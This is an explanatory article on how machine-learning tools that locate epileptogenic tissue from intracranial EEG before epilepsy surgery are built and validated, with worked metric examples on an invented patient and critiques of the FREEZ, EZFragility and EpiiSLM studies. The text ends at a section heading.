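# Validating machine-learning tools that locate epileptogenic tissue before epilepsy surgery

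## What does the surgical team need to know, and what does the tool tell it?

Epilepsy is a brain disorder in which bursts of abnormal electrical activity cause repeated, unprovoked seizures. It affects about 70 million people. Drugs control seizures in most patients but fail in about a third. The International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE), the field's professional body, defines epilepsy as drug-resistant if seizures continue after adequate trials of two suitable and tolerated drug regimens. In focal epilepsy, seizures arise in one part of one side of the brain. If focal epilepsy is drug-resistant, a surgeon may be able to remove or destroy the tissue that starts the seizures.

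*Perils and progress in epilepsy surgery utilization* (Englot, 2026) summarises three randomised trials that support surgery. Among adults with temporal lobe epilepsy, 58% of those who had an operation were free of seizures that impair awareness a year later, against 8% of those who stayed on drugs. In a small trial of early surgery, 11 of 15 operated patients had no seizures in the second year, while none of the 23 patients on drugs alone were seizure-free. Among children and adolescents, 77% were seizure-free after surgery, against 7% on drugs. Patients whose seizures persist after surgery die at roughly five times the rate of people of the same age and sex, while the rate for those who become seizure-free is close to normal. Even so, doctors refer fewer than 1% of drug-resistant patients for evaluation, on average more than 20 years after their seizures began.

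### The path to an operation

The evaluation starts with noninvasive tests. Schuele, Busch and colleagues (2025), in *Seminars in epileptology presurgical epilepsy evaluation*, call this phase 1 and rank video-EEG as its most critical test. The patient spends three or four days in a monitoring unit, with scalp electrodes and a camera recording, while staff reduce antiseizure medication so that seizures occur. Neurologists then match the physical signs of each seizure to the EEG. To rule out more than one seizure source with 90% confidence, the team needs to record seven seizures if it initially thinks the chance of multiple sources is 50%, or three if it thinks the chance is 20%.

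The team also uses MRI to look for a structural cause, such as a scarred hippocampus or a patch of malformed cortex (focal cortical dysplasia). PET measures how much glucose the brain takes up, and between seizures the epileptic region often takes up less. Schuele and colleagues cite a large series of patients with normal MRI in which PET showed an area of reduced uptake in 62%. The team uses memory and language tests, together with functional MRI, to assess which abilities an operation might harm.

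If the findings agree, the patient can go straight to surgery, as about two thirds do. The others need intracranial EEG, which records from electrodes placed on or in the brain. Teams use it when the phase 1 evidence is conflicting or insufficient but still supports a single source that a surgeon could reach, because they need that hypothesis to decide where to put the electrodes.

The usual method today is stereo-EEG (SEEG). A surgeon passes thin depth electrodes through small holes in the skull. Each electrode has a row of recording points, called contacts, a few millimetres apart. *Seizure outcomes and complications associated with stereoelectroencephalography versus subdural electrodes* (Muthiah, Reecher and colleagues, 2025) pooled 81 studies and found that SEEG patients were recorded for 8.7 days on average. Of these patients, 8.0% had a complication, 3.9% had bleeding inside the brain,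 and about 0.2% had permanent neurological damage.

A case conference of neurologists, neurosurgeons, radiologists and neuropsychologists then decides what to offer. Resection removes the tissue. Radiofrequency thermocoagulation heats it through the electrodes already in place, and laser ablation heats it through a separate probe. Neurostimulation leaves the tissue in place and uses an implanted device to reduce seizures. The conference also often advises against any operation. *SEEG-guided therapeutic decision-making in drug-resistant epilepsy* (Codes, Bedoya and colleagues, 2026) reports on 71 consecutive SEEG patients at a Barcelona hospital, of whom 37 had a resection and 34 did not. Nine of the 34 refused surgery. Eight had seizures from several places, and six had seizures from tissue that serves functions such as speech or movement. Seven had improved enough after thermocoagulation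 and a change of drugs, and four no longer had disabling seizures.

Other centres operate on a larger share. In the pooled studies, 74.0% of SEEG patients had a resection. In *Pediatric epilepsy surgery*, Ramantani, Feucht and colleagues (2026) surveyed 61 programmes and found that only 16.2% of invasive evaluations in children ended without resection, disconnection or ablation. These shares differ partly because centres choose different patients to implant. Schuele and colleagues put the share of SEEG patients who cannot be offered a resection at 20% in experienced centres and 45% after implantation in both hemispheres.

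### Seizure-onset zone and epileptogenic zone

After days of recording, clinicians mark the contacts where they see seizures begin. These contacts make up the seizure-onset zone (SOZ). But the surgeon needs to know the epileptogenic zone (EZ), which is the tissue that must be removed for the seizures to stop.

The term EZ has had two meanings. Jean Bancaud and Jean Talairach, the French pioneers of SEEG, meant the region where seizures begin and first organise themselves, which a specialist can read off the recordings. North American authors, according to *The epileptogenic zone*, mean the area to remove, which only the result of an operation can confirm. The North American meaning is the useful one for a surgical team, although no test directly measures the EZ in this sense, so no one can label it contact by contact.

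An invented patient shows how far the two zones can part. She is 31, her MRI is normal, and scalp EEG points to the right temporal lobe. The team implants ten electrodes with 100 contacts, most of them in the temporal lobe and a few in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. In every recorded seizure the first change appears at three contacts in the hippocampus (H1, H2 and H3) and one in the amygdala (A1). These four contacts are her SOZ. Her EZ could still be any of the following:

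- A smaller area. Removing the tissue around H1 and H2 would have been enough, and the rest of the resection costs her some memory for nothing.
- A larger area. Orbitofrontal tissue can start seizures on its own once the hippocampus is gone, so she has the operation and the seizures return.
- Somewhere else. Her seizures start in the insula, a fold of cortex deep to the temporal lobe, where she has no electrode. They reach the hippocampus a moment later. The clinicians have marked the earliest visible change correctly, and it is the seizure arriving.

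Broti, Iwasaki and Ono (2025), in *Machine learning detection of epileptic seizure onset zone from iEEG*, regard the SOZ and EZ as nearly identical when clinicians localise them accurately, but add that the accuracy of both depends on electrode placement. Real cases suggest that the two can differ considerably. Ho, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Epileptogenic Zone Identification in Drug-Resistant Epilepsy*, list the SOZ contacts and the removed contacts of 30 patients in Montreal. In a patient with a frontal dysplasia, clinicians had marked eight SOZ contacts, but the surgeon removed only three of them, plus two neighbours. The patient was seizure-free a year later. Another patient had three SOZ contacts in the cingulate cortex and three in the orbitofrontal cortex. The surgeon removed the cingulate contacts, and the patient was still seizure-free after 42 months. Some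 of the difference may be measurement error, since matching scans from before and after surgery can misplace a contact by several millimetres. Clinicians may also have marked the SOZ too generously.

### How surgeons grade the result

Outcomes after epilepsy surgery are usually graded on the Engel scale. Class I means free of disabling seizures, class II means rare disabling seizures, class III means worthwhile improvement, and class IV means no worthwhile improvement. Patients in class I may still have seizures that don't disable them. For example, Schuele and colleagues describe a woman who was entirely seizure-free a year after laser ablation (class Ia) and who, four years on, had occasional brief sensations that did not disable her (class Ib). On the ILAE's six-step scale, class 1 means no seizures at all.

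The broadest recent figures come from *Epilepsy Surgery Outcomes and Their Determinants*, in which Avigdor, Ho and colleagues pooled individual records of 5,588 patients from 385 studies published up to August 2024. At the last follow-up, a median of two years after surgery, 64.1% had a favourable outcome, defined as Engel class I or ILAE class 1 or 2. The rate was 68.6% after temporal lobe surgery, 57.3% after frontal, 56.0% after parietal and 55.8% after occipital. Patients with tumours did best, at 81.6%. Among patients with a normal MRI, the rate was 58.1% after temporal lobe surgery and 38.7% after parietal. The pool contains only patients whose details researchers chose to publish, and Avigdor and colleagues found mild signs of publication bias, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

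Seizure-freedom rates also fall over time. Avigdor and colleagues cite earlier research in which 50% to 70% of patients were completely seizure-free two years after surgery, 48% to 56% after five years and 42% to 51% after ten.

Any localisation tool would have to beat these numbers, and it is easy to pick the wrong one as the baseline. Ho and colleagues put seizure freedom below 50%, lower than the 64.1% figure, because they count only patients with no seizures at all. Codes and colleagues report favourable outcomes in 71% of their operated patients at 12 months, but they include Engel class II; class I alone was 49%, down from 57% at three months. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated for everyone implanted or only for those who had surgery. *Effect of stereo‐EEG versus subdural EEG on functional and seizure outcome* reports that of 78 patients implanted with SEEG, 60 had surgery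 and 40 became seizure-free, or 51.3% of the 78. Results also vary with the patients a hospital treats, and one that operates mostly on temporal lobe tumours will have excellent results with or without a localisation tool.

### What the tool puts out, and which decisions it could change

A localisation tool scores each contact from the recordings, sometimes with a threshold that turns the scores into a list of suspected contacts. EpiiSLM, built by Ho and colleagues, adds a language model. One model scores the contacts from recordings made between seizures, and the language model then combines these scores with the MRI findings and the clinicians' SOZ to list core contacts and possible additional ones, with its reasons.

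The tool ranks only the contacts that a surgeon implanted. If the invented patient's seizures start in the insula, where the surgeon placed no contacts, the tool cannot identify the insula as the source, but it will still rank a contact elsewhere highest.

Such a score could bear on four decisions:

1. Where to implant. A classifier of intracranial EEG comes too late for the first implantation, though a puzzling result might prompt the team to add electrodes. Software that reads MRI can act earlier. The Morphometric Analysis Program, in routine use at dozens of centres, compares a patient's scan with those of healthy people and highlights cortex that is unusually thick or blurred at its lower edge. Schuele and colleagues show the scan of a 36-year-old woman whose MRI had passed as normal until this program picked out a suspect area. SEEG and surgery followed, and the pathologist confirmed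 a dysplasia.

2. When to stop recording. Ho and colleagues argue that one night of sleep could replace a stay of up to two weeks. That would spare patients days in hospital with electrodes in their heads. It would also mean stopping before the patient has had a typical seizure, and the seizures are what clinicians would use to check the tool.

3. What to remove or heat. A high score just outside the planned resection might persuade a surgeon to widen it, and a low score inside might persuade a surgeon to spare tissue. Thermocoagulation already gives some teams an intermediate test: Codes and colleagues tended to hold off resection in patients who improved after it and to operate on those who did not. The evidence that the response predicts the result of later surgery is thin. *Subsequent epilepsy surgery after SEEG-guided radiofrequency thermocoagulation* pooled three cohorts on this point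 and reached a confidence interval for the odds ratio that ran from 0.19 to 77.91, which is compatible with almost anything.

4. Whether to operate at all. High scores scattered over both hemispheres could lead a conference to turn a patient down, and a tight cluster could tip a doubtful case towards surgery. Both errors do harm. A needless refusal leaves a curable patient with seizures and their risk of death, and a needless operation removes healthy brain. Only the needless operation is likely to come to light, since nobody learns what surgery would have done for a patient who never had it.

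### Measuring whether the scores are right

Researchers grade a tool by comparing its output with a reference standard, a set of contacts they treat as the correct answer. For the invented patient, the reference standard is the four SOZ contacts, and the tool flags every contact that scores 0.5 or more. Ten of her contacts are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Contact | Tool's score | In the SOZ? | Flagged? |
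|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (hippocampus) | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| H2 (hippocampus) | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| O3 (orbitofrontal) | 0.80 | no | yes |
| H3 (hippocampus) | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| T5 (outer temporal) | 0.60 | no | yes |
| A1 (amygdala) | 0.40 | yes | no |
| T6 (outer temporal) | 0.30 | no | no |
| O4 (orbitofrontal) | 0.25 | no | no |
| T7 (outer temporal) | 0.15 | no | no |
| O5 (orbitofrontal) | 0.10 | no | no |

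The tool has three true positives (H1, H2, H3), two false positives (O3, T5), one false negative (A1) and four true negatives. From these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of SOZ contacts that the tool flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 3/4, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of other contacts that it leaves alone: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives) = 4/6, or 67%.
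- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged contacts that belong to the SOZ: true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 3/5, or 60%.

The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen SOZ contact scores above a randomly chosen contact outside the SOZ:

AUC = (pairs in which the SOZ contact scores higher + half of any tied pairs) / all pairs

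Pairing each of the four SOZ contacts with each of the six others gives 24 pairs. The SOZ contact ranks lower in three of them (H3 with O3, A1 with O3, and A1 with T5), so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875.

Raising the threshold to 0.85 leaves only H1 and H2 on the list. PPV rises to 100% and sensitivity falls to 50%, while the AUC stays at 0.875 because the order of the contacts has not changed. A surgeon acts on a list of flagged contacts and cannot judge from the AUC alone how far to trust any of them. The tool also looks better in this table than it would on her full set of 100 contacts. Four of the ten contacts in the table belong to the SOZ, compared with only four of the full 100, and at the same sensitivity and specificity a rarer target generally means a lower PPV.

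Ho and colleagues scored EpiiSLM against the contacts that surgeons had removed from patients who became seizure-free. They made PPV their main measure because a false alarm could lead a surgeon to remove tissue the patient could have kept, whereas a removed contact that the tool didn't flag may have been in healthy tissue that happened to lie within the resection, so counting it as a miss could be unfair. In these patients, the system reached an AUC of 0.939 and a PPV of 0.777, so on average more than a fifth of the contacts it flagged lay outside the tissue whose removal had been enough to stop the seizures.

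## How does a tool turn a brain recording into a list of suspect contacts?

Most localisation tools process a recording in the same order. The software cleans the signal from each contact, cuts it into short windows, computes some numbers from each window, converts the numbers into a score, averages the scores over time, applies a cut-off, and marks the contacts that pass on a picture of the brain. The developer has to choose a setting at every step, and changing a setting can change which contacts are on the list.

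Three tools described in 2026 differ in the recordings or measures they use. *Integrating data across oscillatory power bands predicts the seizure onset zone* (O'Leary, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) presents FREEZ, which uses the strength of the signal during seizures. *Building an Ecosystem of Seizure Localization Methods* (Wang, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) describes EZFragility, which computes neural fragility, an estimate of how small a change at one contact would destabilise the whole network. EpiiSLM, by Ho and colleagues, uses recordings made between seizures.

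| Setting | FREEZ | EZFragility | EpiiSLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | First 20 s of each seizure | Around seizure onset, e.g. 30 s either side | Deep sleep between seizures |
| Frequencies kept | 0.5 to 150 Hz | 0.5 to 150 Hz | Below 100 Hz |
| Window | 2.5 s, moved in 0.5 s steps | User's choice | 30 s |
| Number computed | Power in six frequency bands | Smallest destabilising change | Features learned by a neural network |
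| Combining over time | Vote across seizures | Mean across windows (default) | Mean across windows |
| Cut-off | Score of 0.861 | Top 10% of contacts (default) | Top 5% of contacts, then spatial rules |

### From raw signal to map

Cleaning a recording starts with removing the contacts that the tool should not score. Wang and colleagues inspected each recording by eye and removed noisy channels, channels in white matter, and channels that recorded something other than the brain, such as the heart. This took about half an hour per patient. EpiiSLM instead uses a rule that drops any 30-second interval whose amplitude, variability or power is extreme for that patient. Epileptic spikes are also large and sharp, so the rule may discard some evidence along with noise. Removing a whole channel matters more, because that contact can no longer appear on the list. Wang and colleagues give their own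 review of the channels as one reason their fragility maps may differ from the original ones.

Next, the software re-references the recording. A voltage is a difference between two points, so the software has to decide what to subtract from each contact. FREEZ subtracts the average of all contacts (a common average reference). If one contact out of ten carries a 100-microvolt discharge and the other nine are silent, the average is 10 microvolts. After subtraction, the active contact shows 90 and each silent one shows −10, a small inverted copy of a discharge that didn't occur there. The usual alternative is to subtract the neighbouring contact, which keeps distant activity out but also cancels any signal the two neighbours share.

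A tool that analyzes seizures needs each seizure's start time to cut the signal into windows. O'Leary and colleagues used start times that clinicians had marked and an epileptologist had checked. If the mark is a few seconds late, the first windows may already show the seizure spreading. A 2.5-second window is long enough to measure slow rhythms, but a seizure can spread from the hippocampus to the outer temporal lobe in that time, so both places will look active at once. Fragility calculations use much shorter windows, such as the 250-millisecond windows in *High-performance prediction of epilepsy surgical outcomes based on the genetic neural networks*.

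The sampling rate limits which features a tool can compute, since a digital recording can only represent frequencies below half its sampling rate. The Montreal hospital recorded at 2,000 samples per second. Ho and colleagues reduced the rate to 200 before training, which removes everything above 100 Hz, including the fast oscillations that many epilepsy researchers regard as a sign of epileptogenic tissue.

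A trained classifier then scores each contact by comparing its features with those of contacts that someone has labelled, so the choice of labels affects every score. Fragility needs no training because its formula gives the score directly.

The score changes from window to window, and the software has to reduce it to one number per contact. If one contact scores 0.9 in a tenth of its windows and 0.1 in the rest, and another scores a steady 0.3, the mean ranks the steady contact higher (0.30 to 0.18), while the maximum ranks it lower. EZFragility lets the user choose the mean, median, maximum or minimum. FREEZ flags an electrode if it passes the cut-off in at least half of the patient's seizures. In a patient who has three seizures from one place and one from another, that rule would miss the second source.

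The cut-off can change the list more than any earlier step. The invented patient from the previous section has 100 contacts, four of them in the SOZ. Suppose the 90 contacts missing from her table all score below 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.861, the tool lists H1 and H2, both correct. Listing the top 5% adds O3, H3 and T5, and three of the five listed contacts are correct. Listing the top 10% includes all ten contacts in the table, six of them outside the SOZ. The PPV falls from 100% to 60% to 40%, although the scores haven't changed. A percentage rule also produces a list for every patient, even one whose electrodes all missed the source. A fixed cut-off can return an empty list, which shows the team that no contact stood out.

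The last step is to plot the scores. EZFragility draws a heatmap with contacts on the vertical axis, time on the horizontal axis and colour showing the score. It automatically stretches the colour scale to bring out differences. Small differences between unremarkable contacts can look striking as a result, so readers need the numbers as well as the colours.

### Power during a seizure

FREEZ relies on an old observation that seizures often begin with fast activity at the contacts where they start. O'Leary and colleagues used data from 21 patients with 1,511 electrodes in a public dataset. All had grids and strips of electrodes on the surface of the brain, none had SEEG, and 17 of the 21 had surgery on the temporal lobe. Fourteen became seizure-free.

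For each electrode, the software computes power, meaning how strongly the signal oscillates, in six bands: delta (0.5 to 4 Hz), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 13), beta (13 to 30), gamma (30 to 90) and high gamma (90 to 150). In the seizure-free patients, electrodes in the seizure onset zone (SOZ) had significantly more power than the others in the four fastest bands. In the seven patients whose seizures continued, power did not differ significantly in any band.

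Each band has its own random forest, made up of 100 decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the power values and vote on the answer. A linear model weights the six forests' outputs and combines them into one probability per electrode. O'Leary and colleagues trained the system on the 14 seizure-free patients, using the clinicians' SOZ as the correct answer. They used a leave-one-patient-out test, which trains the model on all patients but one and then scores the one left out.

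The paper's abstract reports a positive predictive value of 96.6% and a specificity of 99.9%, and the body adds that sensitivity was 13.9%. The model found 28 of the 202 electrodes in the seizure onset zone (SOZ), with one false alarm, and found none in five of the 14 patients. Overall accuracy was 81.6%, but a program that flagged nothing would have scored 78.8%, since most electrodes lie outside the SOZ.

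The PPV is also high partly because O'Leary and colleagues chose the cut-off after seeing the scores from the leave-one-patient-out test. They picked the value that caught the most SOZ electrodes while keeping PPV at 95% or above, then reported the PPV at that value. No one has tested the 0.861 cut-off on new patients. With only 29 flagged electrodes, one more false alarm would have lowered the PPV to 93%.

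What the model learned makes physiological sense. Beta power had the largest weight (0.66), followed by high gamma (0.54) and delta (0.51). Over the first 7.5 seconds delta mattered most, followed by high gamma, and then gamma mattered most until 15 seconds. O'Leary and colleagues note that this resembles the "fingerprint" that earlier researchers had found at seizure onset, in which spikes are followed by narrow bands of fast activity while slow activity decreases.

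O'Leary and colleagues also ran the model on the seven patients who still had seizures after surgery, hoping that it would find what the surgeons had missed. It flagged three electrodes that clinicians had marked as SOZ and four that they had not. In one patient, the flagged electrodes lay outside the removed tissue, and the researchers suggested that the clinicians may have marked the wrong place. In another, the flagged electrode lay inside the removed tissue and the seizures continued anyway, which they attributed to poor electrode placement. Either explanation may be right, but these seven patients can't show that the model is wrong if flagged electrodes outside the removed tissue are treated as evidence for the model and those inside it are explained by poor electrode placement.

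A second model in the same paper predicts whether a planned resection will stop the seizures. It was right for 20 of the 21 patients, again at a cut-off chosen to do best on those same patients. Predicting success for every patient would have been right for 14 of them.

### Signs between seizures

Several designs avoid the wait for a seizure by using interictal recordings, made between seizures.

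The oldest interictal sign is the spike, a sharp deflection lasting less than about a tenth of a second. A detector looks for sudden changes that stand out from the background and counts them per minute at each contact. Spikes usually appear over a wider area than the SOZ, so a high count is weak evidence that seizures start at that contact.

High-frequency oscillations are brief bursts between 80 and 500 Hz. Researchers call those below about 250 Hz ripples and the faster ones fast ripples. A typical detector filters the signal to this range, tracks its energy, and records an event when the energy stays above a threshold for at least four cycles (50 milliseconds at 80 Hz, 8 at 500 Hz). The tool then ranks the contacts by events per minute.

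Such a ranking can be wrong for two reasons. Filtering a sharp spike makes the output ring for a few cycles, which looks like an oscillation. Healthy tissue, especially in the hippocampus and visual cortex, also produces ripples, so the contact with the most ripples may be working normally. Fast ripples are more specific to epileptic tissue, but they are rarer and need a high sampling rate. Surgeons have tried resections guided by these oscillations in a randomised trial.

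*Bridging computational and clinical strategies for presurgical identification of epileptogenic networks* makes the more general objection that spikes and oscillations describe one place or a nearly static property of the signal, while seizures arise from regions acting on one another. Some newer interictal tools try to measure that interaction. *Epilepsy* (2026), a news item from the French public research agency CEA, describes a model built on SEEG from 64 patients. The researchers computed 260 features of how contacts fluctuate together and how close the activity is to a tipping point between order and disorder. They compressed these to ten components, trained a classifier on them, and then simplified it to a model with two inputs. A clinician can check two inputs more easily than 260, and a small model is less likely to overfit the data from 64 patients.

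Clinicians can also send a brief electrical pulse through one contact and record the response at all the others. Norris, Chari and colleagues (2024), in *Localising the Seizure Onset Zone from Single-Pulse Electrical Stimulation Responses*, trained neural networks on such responses from 35 patients with 2,066 electrodes, of which 14.4% were in the SOZ. Classifying each electrode by how the rest of the brain responded to a pulse there gave an AUC of 0.574, barely better than chance. Classifying it by its own responses to pulses elsewhere, with the same type of network, gave 0.666. A transformer, which can take in any number of electrodes and learn how much weight to give each, reached 0.730. All the networks were tested on patients absent from their training data. Even the best of these figures is too low for a surgeon to act on, but the first two show that performance can depend considerably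 on whether a tool uses the responses a contact evokes or the ones it records.

### Neural fragility

Fragility treats the brain under the electrodes as a network in balance and asks how little it would take to upset that balance at each contact. The software describes a short window of the recording with one equation:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of voltages at all contacts at one instant, and A is a square table whose entry in row i and column j gives the influence of contact j on contact i one time step later. The software picks the A that best predicts the voltages at each instant from those at the instant before.

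With 100 contacts, the matrix A has 10,000 entries. A 250-millisecond window sampled 1,000 times a second contains about 25,000 voltages, or 2.5 per entry. That is little data for estimating A, so the software adds a penalty that keeps the entries small.

The eigenvalues of A determine whether activity dies away or grows. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which A multiplies a particular pattern of activity at each step. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, any disturbance fades and the network is stable. The fragility calculation finds the smallest change to one contact's connections that brings an eigenvalue to 1 in size, at which point some pattern no longer fades.

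Sritharan and Sarma, in *Fragility in Networks*, derive the answer for a change to a contact's incoming connections, which form one row of A. Li and Huynh (2022), in *Analysis of Neural Fragility*, carry it over to recordings sampled in steps. The argument has three moves:

1. Add an unknown list of changes, Γ, to row k. The changed table has an eigenvalue of 1 exactly when Γ · m = 1, where m is column k of the matrix (I − A)⁻¹ and I is the identity matrix.
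2. Many lists satisfy this. The shortest one points in the same direction as m, so Γ = m / |m|².
3. The size of that change is 1 / |m|.

Since (I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + …, the column m gives the total activity, summed over time, that a single pulse at contact k causes at each contact. The larger these totals, the smaller the change needed to keep the activity going forever.

For example, suppose contact H1 is in the hippocampus and contact T5 is in the outer temporal lobe. Each keeps 60% of its own activity from one time step to the next. H1 also drives T5 with a strength of 0.3, and T5 has no effect on H1.

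A =
| | from H1 | from T5 |
|---|---|---|
| to H1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| to T5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Both eigenvalues are 0.6, so the network is stable. The matrix of echoes, (I − A)⁻¹, is:

| | pulse at H1 | pulse at T5 |
|---|---|---|
| total at H1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| total at T5 | 1.875 | 2.5 |

For H1, |m| = √(2.5² + 1.875²) = 3.125, so the smallest destabilising change is 1/3.125 = 0.32. For T5, |m| = 2.5 and the change is 0.40. H1 is the more fragile contact because its change is smaller. The change for H1 adds 0.256 to the influence of H1 on itself and 0.192 to the influence of T5 on H1. This closes a loop in which the two contacts keep each other active.

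The result depends on which connections the tool changes. The documentation for EZFragility, CRAN's *Compute Neural Fragility for Ictal iEEG Time Series*, describes changes to columns of A, which hold a contact's outgoing connections. The same argument then uses the rows of the echo matrix, which swaps the two values to 0.40 for H1 and 0.32 for T5. This makes T5 the more fragile contact, although H1 drives it. In a real network of 100 contacts the two versions may often agree, but they don't have to.

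The software also checks for instabilities that oscillate, and keeps the smallest change it finds. It then subtracts each contact's value from the largest value in the window and divides the result by that largest value. In the incoming version, H1 scores (0.40 − 0.32)/0.40 = 0.2 and T5 scores 0. The most robust contact always scores 0, so scores can only be compared between contacts in the same patient and window.

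Fragility is calculated from an estimate of A, and Li and Huynh prove that if the error in A is small, the fragility value stays under nearly the same upper limit. This limits extreme values but doesn't guarantee that the contacts keep their order, which is what a surgical team would use. Wang and colleagues found that the original description left some settings unclear, and that its penalty can produce an unstable A for some patients, in which case the calculation has no clear meaning. Their software searches for a penalty that makes A stable. With it they reproduced the published heatmaps of two patients. In one patient they also found the same group of fragile electrodes with four different penalties, but a test in one patient is weak evidence that the method is robust.

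The main clinical evidence comes from *Neural fragility as an EEG marker of the seizure onset zone* (Adam Li and colleagues, 2021), which studied 91 patients at five American centres, 44 of whom had successful surgery. The researchers tested whether the seizure onset zone marked by clinicians stood out as fragile, and predicted failure when it did not. The method correctly predicted 43 of the 47 failures and was right for 76% of patients. The paper compares this with 48% for clinicians, which is the share of operations that worked. The 76% figure implies that the method recognised only about 26 of the 44 successes, so it would have predicted failure for roughly 18 people whom surgery helped. The study shows that the score carries information about the clinicians' choice, but not whether the most fragile contacts are the ones to remove.

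*Neural Fragility of EEG May Help Localize the Seizure Onset Zone* (Li, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose surgeons first destroyed the tissue at three contacts that they believed to be the source of the seizures. The seizures continued until the surgeons destroyed the tissue around three other contacts. The second three contacts had the highest fragility, but the researchers calculated it afterwards and chose which case to show. Three researchers on the 2021 paper hold shares in a company that works on epilepsy data, and a medical device cleared in the United States contains the algorithm.

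More recent research measures fragility in recordings made between seizures. *Interictal neural fragility predicts seizure onset zone and surgical outcomes* reports higher interictal fragility in the seizure onset zone of patients whose surgery succeeded. This approach could help people who have too few seizures to record.

### EpiiSLM

Nobody knows exactly which contacts lie in the epileptogenic zone, but if a patient has no more seizures after surgery, the tissue the surgeon left behind can't have been necessary for them. Ho and colleagues therefore tried to train EpiiSLM to recognize normal tissue and treat departures from it as suspect.

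Training has two phases. The first uses 104,990 minutes (about 73 days) of SEEG from 30 patients in Montreal and needs no labels. The software takes a 30-second interval, deletes random parts of a copy, and adjusts the network until the damaged and intact versions produce similar internal summaries. This teaches the network which features of a recording belong together. Because this phase does not use surgical results, it can include patients whose operations failed. It can also train on the new patient's own unlabelled recording, which takes another one or two days of computing.

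The second phase uses 15 patients in Engel class I. Contacts that were neither in the SOZ nor in the removed tissue count as normal. Two copies of the network then learn different tasks:

- The one-class head maps normal intervals to points inside a small sphere and pushes SOZ intervals away from it. A contact's score is its squared distance from the centre.
- The binary head learns to tell SOZ intervals from normal ones and outputs a probability.

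Healthy cortex could score as far from normal if its type was recorded in few training patients, because it would be unfamiliar to the model. The binary head learns from the clinicians' SOZ, so it will tend to repeat their mistakes. Five of the 15 patients were not completely seizure-free, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that some of these patients' "normal" contacts may be epileptogenic.

The system marks intervals that score above 0.9, averages each contact's results over time and across the two heads, and keeps the top 5% of contacts. It then shortens the list with two spatial rules. First, it drops any contact that is three or more contacts away from the nearest other high-scoring contact, on the assumption that epileptogenic tissue forms clusters. Second, it ranks the electrodes by their highest-scoring contact and keeps them in order until that score drops by more than 0.2 from one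 electrode to the next.

These rules can matter as much as the neural network. In the invented patient, the top 5% are H1, H2, H3, O3 and T5. If O3 and T5 have no high-scoring neighbours, the first rule removes both, leaving three contacts, all correct. But if her seizures came from orbitofrontal tissue that only one contact touched, the same rule would remove that contact.

MedGemma, a language model that Google trained on medical text and images, turns this provisional list into the final one. Ho and colleagues did not train it further on their patients. Besides the scores, the MRI findings and the SOZ, it receives the patient's age, epilepsy type and electrode positions. Because its input includes the clinicians' SOZ, its list is not an independent second opinion on that SOZ. The input also includes pathology, with grades of dysplasia such as "FCD 2A". A pathologist normally assigns these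 grades after examining the removed tissue, so a team planning an operation would not have them yet.

### A simulated brain

The Virtual Epileptic Patient uses a simulation instead of a classifier. It runs on The Virtual Brain, a platform that combines the patient's brain connections, derived from MRI, with the clinicians' hypothesis about the epileptogenic zone (Li, Woodman and colleagues, *Integrating large brain networks and network analysis to understand the epileptogenic zone*, 2018). The simulation divides the brain into regions and models each with a small set of equations, the Epileptor, which produces seizure-like activity once the region's excitability passes a threshold. Regions act on each other along the patient's connections, so a seizure in one can set off seizures in others.

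An early version could only predict where a seizure would spread. In *Individual structural connectivity defines propagation networks in partial epilepsy* (2016), a clinical expert named the EZ, and the researchers made those regions highly excitable and placed all the others equally far from the tipping point. They then used a stability analysis, much like the one behind fragility, to calculate which regions the seizure would recruit next. Because the EZ was an input, this design could not show that the expert had named the wrong regions.

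Later versions search for the excitability values that make the simulated seizures resemble the recorded ones, and propose the most excitable regions as the EZ. The team can also delete a region from the simulation and see whether the seizures stop. Unlike a classifier of contacts, the model covers the whole brain, so it can flag a region that had no electrode, such as the insula in the invented patient. The evidence for such a region is indirect, though. Different combinations of excitability and connection strength can produce nearly the same recording, and using the clinicians' hypothesis as the starting guess biases the result towards it. French hospitals have tested the approach in a clinical trial.

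MRI lesion detectors, such as the Morphometric Analysis Program, use no electrical recording at all and look only for malformed cortex on a scan.

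## What counts as a correct answer?

No test measures the epileptogenic zone (EZ), so researchers score localisation tools against something they can observe. They use the electrode contacts clinicians marked as the seizure-onset zone (SOZ), the contacts surgeons removed from patients who then became seizure-free, the contacts that meet both criteria, or the surgical outcome. A tool's measured accuracy depends heavily on this choice.

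### One list, several scores

In the invented patient, the tool flagged H1, H2, H3, O3 and T5 at a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose she now has an operation. The surgeon removes H1, H2 and A1, together with the outer temporal cortex around T5, T6 and T7, but spares the back of the hippocampus, where H3 lies, to protect her memory. Two years later she is seizure-free. Suppose also that removing the tissue around H1 and H2 would have been enough, though nobody treating her could know that. Over the same ten contacts as before, the tool scores as follows:

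| Reference standard | Contacts that count as correct | PPV | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' SOZ | H1, H2, H3, A1 | 60% | 75% | 0.875 |
| Removed tissue | H1, H2, A1, T5, T6, T7 | 60% | 50% | 0.625 |
| Overlap of the two | H1, H2, A1 | 40% | 67% | 0.857 |
| True EZ (unknowable) | H1, H2 | 40% | 100% | 1.000 |

The tool ranked the two contacts in the true EZ above all the others, so its AUC against the true EZ is perfect, but a researcher could not tell this from the other rows. The PPV is 60% against both the SOZ and the removed tissue, but different contacts count as correct. H3 is a true positive against the SOZ and a false positive against the removed tissue, and T5 is the reverse.

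Surgical outcome is a single result for the whole patient. Suppose a tool flags five electrode contacts, three of them lie in the tissue the surgeon removes, and the patient becomes seizure-free. A researcher who expects success whenever at least half of the flagged contacts are removed would count the tool as right. If the patient's seizures had returned, the researcher would have counted the tool as wrong, even though it flagged the same contacts.

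### How far clinicians agree on the seizure-onset zone

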